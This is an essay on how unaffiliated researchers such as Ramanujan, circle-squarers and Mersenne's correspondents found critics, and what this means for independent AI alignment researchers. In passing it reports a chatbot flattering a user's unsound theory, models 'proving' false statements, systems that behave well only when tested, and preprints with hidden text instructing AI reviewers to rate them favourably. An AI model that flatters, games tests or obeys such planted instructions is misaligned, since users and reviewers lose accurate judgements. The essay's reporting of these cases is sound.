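# How unaffiliated researchers in other fields found critics and colleagues, and what could transfer to independent alignment research

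## What unaffiliated researchers lack and how the precedents are compared

An unaffiliated (or independent) researcher does research without a post at a university, company or institute. Such researchers have contributed to mathematics, the natural sciences and software over several centuries, and they have found readers and critics in very different ways. Some wrote letters to strangers, while others relied on well-connected correspondents to pass manuscripts along, worked for years with a professional partner, or sent changes to public software projects. More recently, some have joined mathematical collaborations in which a program checks each contribution.

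AI alignment is a young field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. People with no employer do some of this work, living on short grants or savings and posting their results on web forums. Whether they could find critics and colleagues the way unaffiliated researchers in other fields did depends first on what they lack.

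### What an institution supplies besides a salary

In *Invisible academics and the challenges of being an independent scholar*, a blog post for the Higher Education Policy Institute in Britain, Fawcett lists the most visible losses: access to paywalled journals, access to laboratories, and easier access to research funding. A survey of human participants may also need ethics approval that only an institution grants, and lacking it can limit where the findings are published. Fawcett needed an institutional login even to look up the dictionary definition of "academic". John Milliken, a commenter on the post, adds that universities both employ academics and legitimise their work, two functions that he says have become "unnecessarily fused". Someone who loses the job therefore also loses the standing, including an email address that makes strangers more likely to open their messages.

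Besides access and standing, a working research group provides help with a piece of work before outsiders see it. It supplies a first reader, meaning the first competent person outside the author's own circle to examine the work, because supervisors and examiners have to read what students hand in. The same people then read later drafts, which matters because an author usually answers the first serious objection with a repair that also needs checking. Colleagues know which approaches have already failed, and somebody reruns the code or goes through the proof at a seminar. When the work is finished, the institution's name helps the author get credit that employers and funders recognise.

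In AI safety, a field that includes alignment as well as misuse, security and policy, some of this can be roughly priced. MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks. It also provided a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel, a mentor and a dedicated research manager. The stipend may be the part that fellows could most easily do without. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part for no stipend, while 82% called their peers, and 72% the mentorship, either the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value. The respondents had chosen both to attend and to answer the survey, so these percentages probably overstate the programme's value. Even after the programme, 46% of them wanted more connections to research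 collaborators, and one described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

Funders can also easily pay an institution. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform that also funds AI safety work, describes a $5 million fund that the company Mercor announced in September 2026. Its awards go to the researcher's institution, so researchers without one are ineligible.

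### Who does alignment research independently

Developers train a modern AI system on very large amounts of text and then reward it for responses that people or other programs rate highly. Because they do not specify its behaviour directly, it may differ from what they intended. For example, a system can learn to please its raters instead of telling them the truth, or to behave well only when it detects a test. Some alignment researchers run experiments on this, for instance by deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether their methods detect it. Others try to read a model's internal computations, or prove theorems about idealised systems. Conceptual alignment work consists of arguments, definitions and threat models, without proofs or experiments to settle whether they are right.

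Modern alignment research started outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Companies and non-profits now do much of the work, and publishing without a university's help is still common.

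Much of that publishing happens on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of an online community interested in human rationality, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, people must first win "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. According to the site, people usually earn that trust by posting a lot of good alignment writing on LessWrong. Among surveyed MATS alumni, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, and LessWrong posts were the most common form, at 45%.

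The forums are quick and free to read, and Transformer credits them with detailed, good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues. It is less certain that they provide sustained criticism and credit. One MATS alumnus worried that a result written up there would get some upvotes and then slip "into oblivion". Krueger has written on LessWrong that some established academics see its contributors as confident beginners, so a reputation earned there may count for little elsewhere.

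Independent researchers live mostly on grants, unless they live on savings or do their research in the evenings after another job. For years the obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, which by EA Funds' count made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. It regularly funded individuals. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but Manifund found only 20 for 2025 in the fund's public database, and the fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers' announcement, gives several reasons, including the arrival of other funders and the managers' wish to do other things. Another reason was that some grants, including those to individuals, were legally complex for the charity that housed the fund and took disproportionate time.

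Other funding has replaced it, in grants of different sizes. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, including some for biosecurity. It made nearly all of them that year. The average grant is a little over $7,000, which pays for a project or a trip more often than for a year's research. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in about five days, and also offers up to $200,000 to people moving into the field full-time. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, accepts individuals and expects most grants to stay below $150,000, though it had published none by November. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors pool their judgement, expected to give about $45 million to organisations and individuals in its first round. ILIAD, a smaller funder of foundational alignment work, says it supports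 researchers outside the usual academic pathways, among others. The largest donors mostly look for their own grantees, and some do not answer unsolicited proposals.

Nobody knows how many independent alignment researchers there are. In a 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bene reported finding no census of the AI safety workforce that separates stable jobs from fellowships, grant-funded independent work and unemployment. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has collected similar data since 2024 but, as far as Bene could tell, has not published the employment results. The existing figures count other groups. A 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time equivalents covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out independents. The number of places on research fellowships, many of them short or part-time, is projected to be 2,000 to 2,500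 in 2026.

People also disagree about what "alignment" means, which makes counting researchers harder. In June 2026 a LessWrong post, *PSA*, said that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. One commenter replied that a few hundred people do what the commenter would call direct alignment work, and others in the thread argued over whether to count work on making today's models more honest. None of them distinguished employed researchers from independent ones.

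The closest thing to a proportion comes from MATS, whose 2024 survey found that 29% of respondents, about 21 out of 72, said they were conducting alignment research independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from about 13%, if none of the others did independent research, to about 67%, if all of them did. A smaller MATS follow-up found that 33% of one cohort were pursuing independent research in December 2024 and 17% were still without employment. Bene notes that this cohort had 18 members, so those percentages represent six people and three people. Both samples also consist of people who got through a selective programme, and exclude the many more who never entered one.

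Independence is also not always chosen or permanent. MATS attributed the unemployment in that cohort partly to there being too few safety positions for the number of interested researchers. Bene describes people who move from a fellowship to an extension to a grant and then to another fellowship. They may have a mentor and an office during a fellowship and lose both when it ends. In a dataset of 647 alumni of nine programmes, 21.5% had done more than one.

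### Four properties that decide which routes are open

How an outsider can get a piece of work examined depends largely on four properties of the work and its field.

Contributions differ in how much time and skill it takes to decide whether they are correct. Anyone with a computer can confirm a claimed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors, but two experts may spend a week on an argument that future AI systems will deceive their overseers and still disagree.

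Divisibility is how far a problem splits into parts that people can work on separately. Volunteers searching for large primes can each test their own range of candidates, but nobody can usefully write the middle of an argument while its opening is still in doubt.

The supply of willing reviewers is the number of competent people who will read a stranger's work and the hours they will give it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher recruiting for a small group called Dovetail, told Transformer that people he already knew were much easier to take on than a "random person from the internet", whom he had to vet first.

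Harm from working in the open is the damage that sharing work early or publicly can do. For example, a researcher who posts a new way around a chatbot's safeguards, hoping that others will test it, also makes it available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

If *N* pieces of unsolicited work arrive in a year, each takes *c* hours to check, and reviewers together offer *H* hours, the share that can get a proper reading is at most *H*/(*cN*). Grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a single $1 million round in 2026. At an assumed two hours each, reading every application in full would occupy one person for 29 working weeks, and a research manuscript usually takes far longer than a grant application.

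Readers who are short of time decide quickly, from signs they can see at a glance, which unsolicited work deserves a full reading. An institutional address is one such sign. It is a poor substitute for reading, but readers rely on it most when the work takes a lot of effort to check, and hardly care about the author's standing when they can check the work easily. Divisible work is easier to get read because several people can each read a short part. If the work could cause harm, the author can safely show it to fewer people, which makes readers harder to find.

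### What famous outsiders can and cannot prove

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by only those members who got through some selection process. We remember Srinivasa Ramanujan, the clerk in Madras whose letters won him a place among Cambridge mathematicians, but we know very little about the people whose letters went unanswered. His case proves that a route exists, but we can't tell how often it works without knowing how many people tried it. The same bias affects what we know about societies and online projects, since those that attracted nobody leave few records. The dispute over whether precedent favours independent alignment work depends largely on how much weight one gives the famous cases.

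The bias runs in both directions. A successful outsider often accepts a job offer and from then on looks like an insider, so a list of lifelong amateurs omits some of the people who benefited from working outside.

Records that include failures are better evidence because they show how many tried. Grantmaking.ai's round funded 33 of its 581 applicants, a little under 6%. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction by people, funded eight of more than 100 in its first round. These rates measure how often applicants obtained money, not how good their research was, and the applicants included organisations.

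Another difficulty with the older precedents is that "unaffiliated" used to mean something else. Before the nineteenth century very few people drew a salary for research as such. Universities paid professors chiefly to teach, a handful of royal academies paid stipends, and most investigators lived on inherited money, the church, medicine, the law or a patron. Research became a profession only as universities, first in Germany, made it part of a professor's job and began to train students for it. The English word "scientist" dates from the 1830s. An author without a post in 1650 was therefore writing largely for readers who had none either, and who could infer nothing about the quality of the work from the lack of one. Today the reader usually has a post and can use the author's lack of one as a quick way to judge the work.

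Many of the earlier amateurs also had the benefits of an affiliation without a formal position. Charles Darwin never held a university post, but family money, a Cambridge education and a fellowship of the Royal Society gave him the time, critics and standing that a department now provides.

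## How an unknown researcher gets a first reader

Srinivasa Ramanujan had none of Darwin's advantages. He was born in 1887 to a poor Brahmin family in southern India. He neglected every college subject except mathematics, lost his scholarship, and failed the examinations he needed for a degree. In 1912 he became a clerk at the Port of Madras. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy became his most important reader, but several other people looked at his work before Hardy did.

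### The readers before Hardy

Ramanujan's first long article, on a sequence of fractions called the Bernoulli numbers, appeared in the *Journal of the Indian Mathematical Society* in December 1911. According to his friend P. V. Seshu Aiyar, whose recollections Hardy quotes in the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, the editor returned it more than once because its methods were so terse and its presentation so unclear that ordinary readers could hardly follow it. The editor's criticism was useful, and Hardy mentioned the published paper in his first reply to Ramanujan.

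C. L. T. Griffith, who taught at the Engineering College in Madras, then sent some of Ramanujan's results to his own former teacher in England, M. J. M. Hill of University College London. Hill (1912) answered that he could not study the Bernoulli paper during term, but that Ramanujan had clearly fallen into the pitfalls of divergent series, sums that do not settle on a finite value. All three series Griffith had sent added up to infinity. Hill recommended a textbook, complained of undefined symbols and a reference to a section that did not exist, and explained how to submit a paper to the London Mathematical Society, which would pass it to an expert.

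Hill's response was fair given what he had in front of him. One claim was that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, which is false in the ordinary sense of a sum. *Who Was Ramanujan?* (Wolfram, 2016) explains the claim using the Riemann zeta function, which adds up 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum is finite. Mathematicians can extend the function to other values of *s*, and at *s* = −1 the extended function equals −1/12. Ramanujan had a workable idea of what such a sum could mean, but he had not explained it to Hill.

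Seshu Aiyar then gave him a better target. When Ramanujan showed him some theorems on prime numbers, Aiyar referred him to Hardy's short book *Orders of Infinity*. On page 36 Hardy had written the number of primes below *x* as

π(*x*) = ∫ d*t*/log *t* + ρ(*x*),

where the integral runs from 2 to *x* and ρ(*x*) is the error left over, and had remarked that nobody had yet determined the exact order of that error. Ramanujan said that he had. Aiyar suggested that he write to Hardy and enclose some other results as well. Neville, in *From Obscurity to Fame*, objects for this reason to Hardy's habit of calling Ramanujan his discovery, since "Ramanujan chose Hardy".

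Many accounts add that two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, had already turned Ramanujan down, but the evidence is thin. *Baker & Hobson*, a web page of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (IMSc) in Chennai, quotes the novelist C. P. Snow, a friend of Hardy in his later years, who wrote that two eminent English mathematicians had returned the manuscripts without comment. Snow gave no names and said that Hardy had concealed them out of chivalry. The page takes the names from a 1980 book by A. Nandy. Wolfram attributes them to Hardy's collaborator John Littlewood, who mentioned them shortly before his death, 64 years after the event. Wolfram also says that neither man responded, which does not fit Snow's account that the manuscripts were returned. Littlewood was in Cambridge in 1913 and had no obvious reason to invent the story, so Ramanujan probably did write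 to them, but whether either man read what he sent is unknown. Wolfram thinks they were poor choices anyway, because neither worked close to Ramanujan's subjects.

### Why Hardy read on

Ramanujan's letter to Hardy of 16 January 1913 began badly. He introduced himself as a clerk on £20 a year with no university education. He then presented an already fairly well-known way of extending the factorial function as his own, and wrote that local mathematicians could not follow him in his "higher flights". The enclosed pages listed about 120 theorems, almost entirely without proof.

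Accounts of what followed differ in detail. In Snow's version, which IMSc summarises, Hardy was bored and irritated at breakfast, went about his day and his game of tennis with the formulas at the back of his mind, and sent for Littlewood. They met at about nine in the evening and decided before midnight that the writer was a genius. In the University of Cambridge's *The man who taught infinity*, Hardy brought up the letter over claret and port after dinner in Trinity College, and the discussion continued the next day and beyond. Snow was a child in 1913 and wrote more than fifty years later, so his account of a verdict before midnight may be too neat. Neville, who was in Cambridge at the time, recalled that people first suspected a hoax made of familiar theorems in disguise.

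Hardy's account in his published lectures, *Ramanujan* (1940), is more useful than any of these. He went through fifteen representative formulas and described how an ordinary professional mathematician would react to them. He looked first for anything he recognised. One formula was a classical result of Laplace's, L. J. Rogers had published another in 1907, and a third resembled things Hardy had proved. He then tried two integrals, a subject on which he was an expert, and proved both "with a good deal more trouble than I had expected". Some infinite series looked harder still and convinced him that Ramanujan had general theorems he was not disclosing. The last formulas he discussed were continued fractions, in which each denominator contains a further fraction without end, and they defeated him completely.

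Hardy concluded that Ramanujan's formulas had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to make them up. He also considered fraud, but dismissed it because he thought great mathematicians were more common than "humbugs of such incredible skill".

His confidence in the formulas he could not prove rested partly on the ones he could. Ramanujan had been right where Hardy knew the answer and right again where Hardy could work it out. Formulas like these are also cheap to test without a proof. One of the continued fractions in the letter states that

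1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = [√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2] · e^(2π/5).

Both sides come to 0.998136. A reader with a table of logarithms could confirm the agreement in a few minutes without knowing why it holds. Someone bluffing would be unlikely to match six decimal places by luck.

Hardy took Ramanujan's letter seriously because of the additional formulas, which Seshu Aiyar had told Ramanujan to include. The formula for the primes that had prompted the letter was wrong, and Hardy needed several letters to explain why. If Ramanujan had sent only that formula, Hardy might well have taken him for another amateur claiming to have solved a famous problem.

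### What Hardy's criticism contained

Hardy replied on 8 February. MacTutor's *8th February* reproduces the opening of his letter, in which he asked for proofs and sorted the results into three groups: those already known or easily deduced, those new but more curious than important, and those that seemed both new and important. According to Wolfram, Hardy immediately placed only the statements about primes in the last group, and he warned that almost everything depended on how rigorous the proofs were.

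Ramanujan was most pleased about the results Hardy already knew, because they showed that his methods gave correct answers. He declined to describe those methods in a letter. He wrote that if he had explained them, Hardy would have reacted as "the London Professor", Hill, had. Instead, he asked Hardy to verify the results and to send a sympathetic letter that might help him win a scholarship, since he was "already a half starving man".

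The exchange was slow and sometimes tense. Littlewood suspected that Ramanujan was withholding proofs for fear of theft, and Hardy told him so. In a letter of 17 April, *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* (1913), Ramanujan replied that he was "a little pained" by the suggestion and that only two of the three long letters Hardy mentioned had reached him. This time he attempted a proof about the primes, and said he did not accept that his formula was wrong.

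In a later letter (*Hardy to Ramanujan*), Hardy went through Ramanujan's argument step by step. He marked some of it as correct and noted one result that was true but that Ramanujan had not proved. He believed another inference was false, though he could not construct a counterexample offhand, and wrote that he could "make nothing" of a further step. He and Littlewood had proved one of the statements themselves, with great difficulty. Hardy wrote that with so many gaps it was no wonder the result was wrong, but he also called the argument remarkable and ingenious. He offered to try to get a different piece of work published in England if Ramanujan would write out the proof in full, and told him to look up E. H. Neville, a Trinity colleague who was lecturing in Madras. He apologised for the delay, remarking that answering Ramanujan was "not entirely trifling business".

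Ramanujan could hardly have found the underlying mistake alone, because he did not know the theory of functions of a complex variable. The zeta function equals zero at infinitely many complex numbers, and each zero adds a wave-like correction to the count of primes. Hardy wrote in the obituary that Ramanujan's account of the primes was what the theory might be if those zeros did not exist. Ramanujan had found the main terms correctly, but his approximations were far less accurate than he supposed. Further calculation in Madras was unlikely to supply the missing theory, whereas a specialist could see what was wrong from an outline.

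Hardy's interest had practical effects too. By April 1913 the University of Madras had given Ramanujan a scholarship of £60 a year for two years, at the urging of the meteorologist Gilbert Walker, who had seen his work in 1912. When Neville proposed bringing Ramanujan to Cambridge, Hardy grew nervous about money and forwarded an India Office memorandum that Neville describes as the "We-have-heard-of-those-untaught-geniuses-before" type. Neville ignored it, and Ramanujan arrived in April 1914. Hardy's support did not win over every reader. According to the Royal Society's catalogue, Hardy complained in a letter to Joseph Larmor that William Burnside had tried "to squash" one of Ramanujan's papers at the London Mathematical Society.

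### The Paris Academy stops reading

Hardy could ignore letters from strangers, but the Royal Academy of Sciences in eighteenth-century Paris was expected to judge the work that people sent it. Much of that work concerned squaring the circle, which means using a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, counts more than three hundred memoirs on the subject from 1686 until 3 May 1775, when the Academy voted not to receive or examine any more.

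La Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans, wrote the memoir that prompted the vote, having already received a severe report in 1772. He made π equal to 256/81 by defining the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. The Academy gave four reasons for its decision. First, James Gregory and Newton had shown that a more general version of the problem was impossible, which made the original look impossible too. Second, the Academy had found over more than seventy years that criticising these papers did not dissuade their authors. Third, a popular rumour held that governments had promised large rewards for a solution. Fourth, some circle-squarers had ruined their families.

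Jacob finds the last of these exaggerated. Of about 150 authors she has identified, only ten or so behaved unreasonably in defending their work. The claim that criticism was useless had more support, though the academicians disagreed about it. Between 1742 and 1745 the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert wrote six reports on ten successive memoirs by a cleric named Ancelot, all containing the same error in slightly different form. By 1750 d'Alembert was taking 87 days to write four lines on another man's paper, although the average report took about ten days. Other members, including Étienne Bézout, Alexandre Pingré and Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, still thought a clear explanation of the mistake could educate an author.

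Before the Academy refused outright, it tried several ways to reduce the work. It named one or two examiners instead of the four or five that a learned subject would get, and it left some papers unanswered. Its most ingenious device was François Nicole's tables of the areas of regular polygons drawn inside and outside a circle. The circle's area must lie between theirs, so an examiner could reject any value of π outside the limits by looking it up. This check took almost no effort and could never reject a correct value, but it did not end the correspondence. Nicole used his tables against an author named Clerget, whose value for π was right to six decimal places, and wrote four dense pages on the case. Clerget responded with a 65-page sequel defending himself against three academies.

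The timing of the refusal depended a good deal on one reviewer, Jeaurat, who had written nearly all the reports on circle-squaring for more than ten years. In 1775 he took over an astronomical almanac and no longer had the time. Other members were also busier, and nobody replaced him.

The Academy did not yet have a proof that squaring the circle is impossible. Johann Heinrich Lambert had shown that π is not a ratio of whole numbers, but Ferdinand Lindemann did not prove the impossibility until 1882. August Crelle, who founded a leading mathematical journal and advised the Prussian education ministry, disagreed with the Academy. Schubring (2017), in *Conflitos entre matemáticos profissionais e amadores*, reports that Crelle read attempted solutions carefully and explained the errors to their authors, arguing in 1841 that without a proof of impossibility nobody could reject them in advance.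 This was easier for him than for Paris, since the Prussian files contain only 40 authors between 1820 and 1890. After Lindemann's proof the ministry grew suspicious of the authors, and in 1887 it asked the police whether a retired mason who had sent in a solution was insane, but they knew nothing against him.

### A prize, and a form for refusing it

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Unlike circle-squaring, it was a problem somebody might solve. Paul Wolfskehl, a banker's son who had studied mathematics after multiple sclerosis ended his medical career, left 100,000 marks for a proof. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced the prize in 1908.

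The Academy logged 621 items in the first year. According to Schubring, that count includes inquiries, and about 100 of the items were actual solutions, an estimate based on the surviving folders. Another 70 came in the second year and 63 in 1910, and the estimated total over the life of the prize is about 5,000. *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Corry, 2007) gives more than a thousand false proofs published between 1908 and 1912. If both sets of figures are right, most of those proofs must never have been sent to Göttingen.

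The Academy considered only printed work that was on sale or had appeared in a periodical. It expected this rule to keep amateurs out, since publication suggested that somebody competent had already read the proof. But because a prize depended on publication, authors found ways to publish without such a reading. They paid to print their own booklets, some no more than seven pages long, or published in insurance magazines and a railway engineers' bulletin.

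Albert Fleck, a practising physician in Berlin who had studied mathematics before medicine, did much of the checking, and his desk became known as the "Fermat clinic". The Academy sent him all 63 entries from 1910. He also wrote 97 of the 111 reviews of false proofs that one mathematical journal published between 1909 and 1911, and the Berlin Academy of Sciences gave him a silver medal for this work. Although Fleck held no university post, the faulty proofs he dealt with included attempts by Lindemann, the professor who had settled the circle problem.

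Edmund Landau, who took charge of the prize correspondence after arriving in Göttingen in 1909, is said to have had a reply form printed. It thanked the sender for the manuscript and said that the first mistake, on page __, line __, invalidated the proof. A student read the manuscript and filled in the blanks. Corry calls the story well known but cites no document for it, so it may be embellished. The method is sound either way. A proof fails at its first irreparable error, so the reader can stop there and tell the author exactly where it fails. This wouldn't work for an essay, which may still be right even if one paragraph is bad.

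Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, completed a correct proof in 1995. Singh writes in *The Wolfskehl Prize* that the Academy took two years to verify it before paying him, and that one or two amateur proofs were still arriving each week.

### The arithmetic of screening

If a fraction *p* of submissions is good and a full reading takes *t* hours, a reader who reads everything spends *t*/*p* hours per good piece. The Wolfskehl Prize drew about 5,000 entries, of which one was a correct proof, so reading them all would have taken about 5,000 hours even at an hour each.

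Now suppose the reader first spends *s* hours on a quick look, which passes a share *a* of the good work and a share *b* of the bad. The average submission then costs *s* hours of screening plus *t* hours for every piece that gets through, and it yields *pa* good pieces. The cost of each find becomes

[*s* + *t*(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)] / (*pa*).

The figures here are only illustrative. If one submission in 500 is good and a full reading takes five hours, finding each good one takes 2,500 hours without screening. Adding a five-minute quick look (*s* = 1/12) that passes half of the good work and 1% of the bad reduces this to about 138 hours, but the other half of the good work is lost.

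If two out of a thousand submissions are good, the reader spends about 83 hours glancing at all of them and 55 hours reading the eleven or so that pass, and finds one of the two. The other is among the 989 rejected papers, and reading all of those would take more than 4,900 hours. Good work can therefore go unread even when the reader is fair-minded, though its author may blame prejudice.

Screening reduces the time spent per find whenever *s* is less than *t*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). With the figures above, any check that takes less than about 2.4 hours saves time overall. The gap between *a* and *b* matters most. If good and bad work pass equally often, even a quick check wastes time. For circle-squaring, *p* was zero, so no screen could have improved the Paris Academy's results, and refusing everything took the least time.

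An author cannot change *p* but can influence the rest. Ramanujan wrote to Hardy, who could test many of his formulas quickly (a low *s*) and was unusually likely to recognise good ones (a high *a*). Writing to more people also helps. If each reader has an independent one-in-two chance of recognising a good piece, the chance that at least one of three will is seven in eight. The real gain is smaller because readers tend to rely on the same signs. And if every author writes to three times as many people, each reader has three times as much to screen.

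### Screening after AI learned to write papers

For most of the twentieth century, clumsy prose and odd notation helped readers recognise weak work. Language models now let almost anyone produce fluent text in the standard format, which raises *b*, and they make papers quicker to write, which probably lowers *p*. If the quick look in the example passed 10% of the bad work instead of 1%, the time needed for each find would rise from 138 hours to about 587. If the good share also halved, to one in a thousand, it would rise to about 1,170 hours.

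Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) measured part of this change in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, a study of about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). After researchers' writing began to show signs of AI assistance, they posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on two servers for biology and the social sciences. Papers with more complex writing had previously been more likely to be published in journals, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. The study was observational and inferred AI use from word patterns, so researchers who adopted the tools may have differed from the rest in other ways. Software maintainers report a similar influx of AI-written bug reports, and moderators of alignment forums have had to set rules of their own.

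arXiv has never offered peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like a scholarly contribution, and since 2004 many new authors have also needed an endorsement from somebody who already publishes there in the same field. The endorser vouches that the author and paper belong in the field, without having to check that the results are correct. For years an address at a recognised institution was often enough to exempt a newcomer. In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting such an address by itself, so that first-time authors generally need a personal endorsement wherever they work. This removes one advantage that employed researchers had on paper. In practice a doctoral student can ask a supervisor, while an unaffiliated author may have to persuade a stranger to read an email.

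The server's computer science section had gone further in October 2025. It stopped taking survey articles and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, and language models had made them easy to produce. A researcher with a position paper therefore has to find critical readers elsewhere before posting it there.

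### AI models as first readers

Language models can also comment on papers. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 comment on several thousand papers and compared its points with those of the human reviewers. For papers from *Nature* family journals, about 31% of the model's points overlapped with those of a given reviewer, compared with about 29% between two human reviewers. In a separate survey of 308 researchers who received such feedback on their own papers, 57% called it helpful or very helpful, and 82% found it more useful than the comments of at least some human reviewers. The overlap shows that the model raised the sort of points reviewers raise, but not that those points were correct, and the survey had no control group.

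*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A language-model system commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews, flagging vague or mistaken criticism. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which judged them more informative. The trial measured the quality of the reviews, so it could not show whether the conference picked better papers as a result.

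This kind of help is worth more to someone with no colleagues than to a professor. A model can catch undefined symbols and missing sections of the kind that annoyed Hill before a stranger loses patience with the paper. The models in these studies are also long out of date, and newer ones are much stronger at mathematics.

The opposite danger is that a researcher gets praise from a model for an unsound theory. Petrov and colleagues (2025) built the *BrokenMath* test by altering competition problems so that the statements to be proved were false. GPT-5, the best model they tried, produced a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but users who cannot spot the faulty step themselves are most at risk.

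In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported on a corporate recruiter near Toronto who spent three weeks and about 300 hours developing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and each time the chatbot reassured him. It also encouraged him to alert experts, almost none of whom answered. He began to doubt the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which had not seen the conversation and put the chance that the theory was true close to zero. Asking ChatGPT again had not helped him judge the theory, because its later answers depended on everything it had already said. Asking for the first serious error in a new conversation comes closer to what Landau's student did.

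When readers use an AI model to screen papers, authors can try to manipulate it. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints containing hidden text, such as white letters on a white page, that instructed AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. The Göttingen Academy's print-only rule failed in much the same way, since authors satisfied it without doing the work it was supposed to indicate.

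A letter to a stranger has the best chance when the recipient already cares about the question, can confirm part of the work in minutes, and still has time to spare, which Jeaurat no longer had in 1775. Work that can't be checked quickly depends much more on someone the reader trusts. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, relied on the physician Reinier de Graaf to introduce him to the Royal Society.

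## Correspondence networks and the people who ran them

A handful of people in seventeenth-century Europe did what De Graaf had done for one draper, but for dozens of correspondents at a time. These intermediaries received work from people who often did not know one another, decided who ought to see it, and passed the replies back. There were no scientific journals before 1665, so an author far from a big city could hardly manage without an intermediary. The busiest in the 1630s and 1640s was Marin Mersenne, a friar in Paris.

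### How Mersenne's network worked

Mersenne (1588–1648) belonged to the Minims, a strict religious order, and lived in their house in Paris from 1619. He translated Galileo, wrote a large work on music and carried out experiments on falling bodies. From about 1633, he gathered mathematicians on Thursdays at the homes of friends and protectors and set them problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marin Mersenne* (2018). Through letters, he brought in people who lived too far away to come regularly, including Pierre Fermat, a magistrate in Toulouse, and René Descartes, who had moved to the Dutch Republic.

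Mersenne thought letters had advantages over meetings. Goldstein (2013), in *Routine Controversies*, quotes his wish for an academy of all France, if not all Europe, that would do its business by letter. He wrote that people often disputed one another's opinions so heatedly in conversation that it put some of them off.

Mersenne took a question from a book, a visitor or a letter, or made one up, and sent it to the people he thought could answer it. He forwarded their answers to others and carried any objections back. Some letters addressed to him were meant for somebody else. In one, Fermat cut an explanation short, remarking that he had said enough for Bernard Frenicle de Bessy, a Parisian who specialised in number problems, to understand him. Mersenne also knew most of the addresses that Descartes kept secret, so anyone who wanted to reach Descartes had to go through him. In return for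 answers, he supplied Descartes with books, news and help with printing. About a quarter of Descartes's known letters, 146 of them, are to Mersenne.

Goldstein studied the part of Mersenne's correspondence that deals with numbers, about 160 letters written by or to 46 people. Few of them could have known which of the others cared about a given question, but because Mersenne acted as an intermediary, they only needed to write to him.

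They had little else in common. The wider network included monks, craftsmen and a princess, Elisabeth of Bohemia. Fermat knew the Greek mathematicians and their modern commentators thoroughly, while Frenicle worked without symbolic algebra. Claude Bredeau, whom Mersenne valued on musical questions, had trouble reading one of Mersenne's books because nobody had taught him mathematics. The correspondents also sometimes used the same words to mean different things. When André Jumeau de Sainte-Croix asked in 1636 for numbers made of "only" three squares, Fermat sent a general solution, and Mersenne replied that Sainte-Croix had meant something stricter.

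### Why they exchanged numbers

These people could most easily exchange problems whose answers were numbers. Half of the correspondents, in more than fifty letters, discussed "aliquot parts", the period's term for a number's proper divisors, which are the whole numbers that divide it exactly, excluding the number itself. One popular question was which numbers have proper divisors that add up to a multiple of the number.

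The number 672 is an example. It has 23 proper divisors, from 1, 2 and 3 up to 224 and 336, and they sum to 1,344, which is twice 672. Nobody needs to list them to check this. Since 672 = 2⁵ × 3 × 7, the sum of all its divisors is

(1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) × (1 + 3) × (1 + 7) = 63 × 4 × 8 = 2,016,

because multiplying out the brackets produces each divisor exactly once. Taking away 672 itself leaves 1,344.

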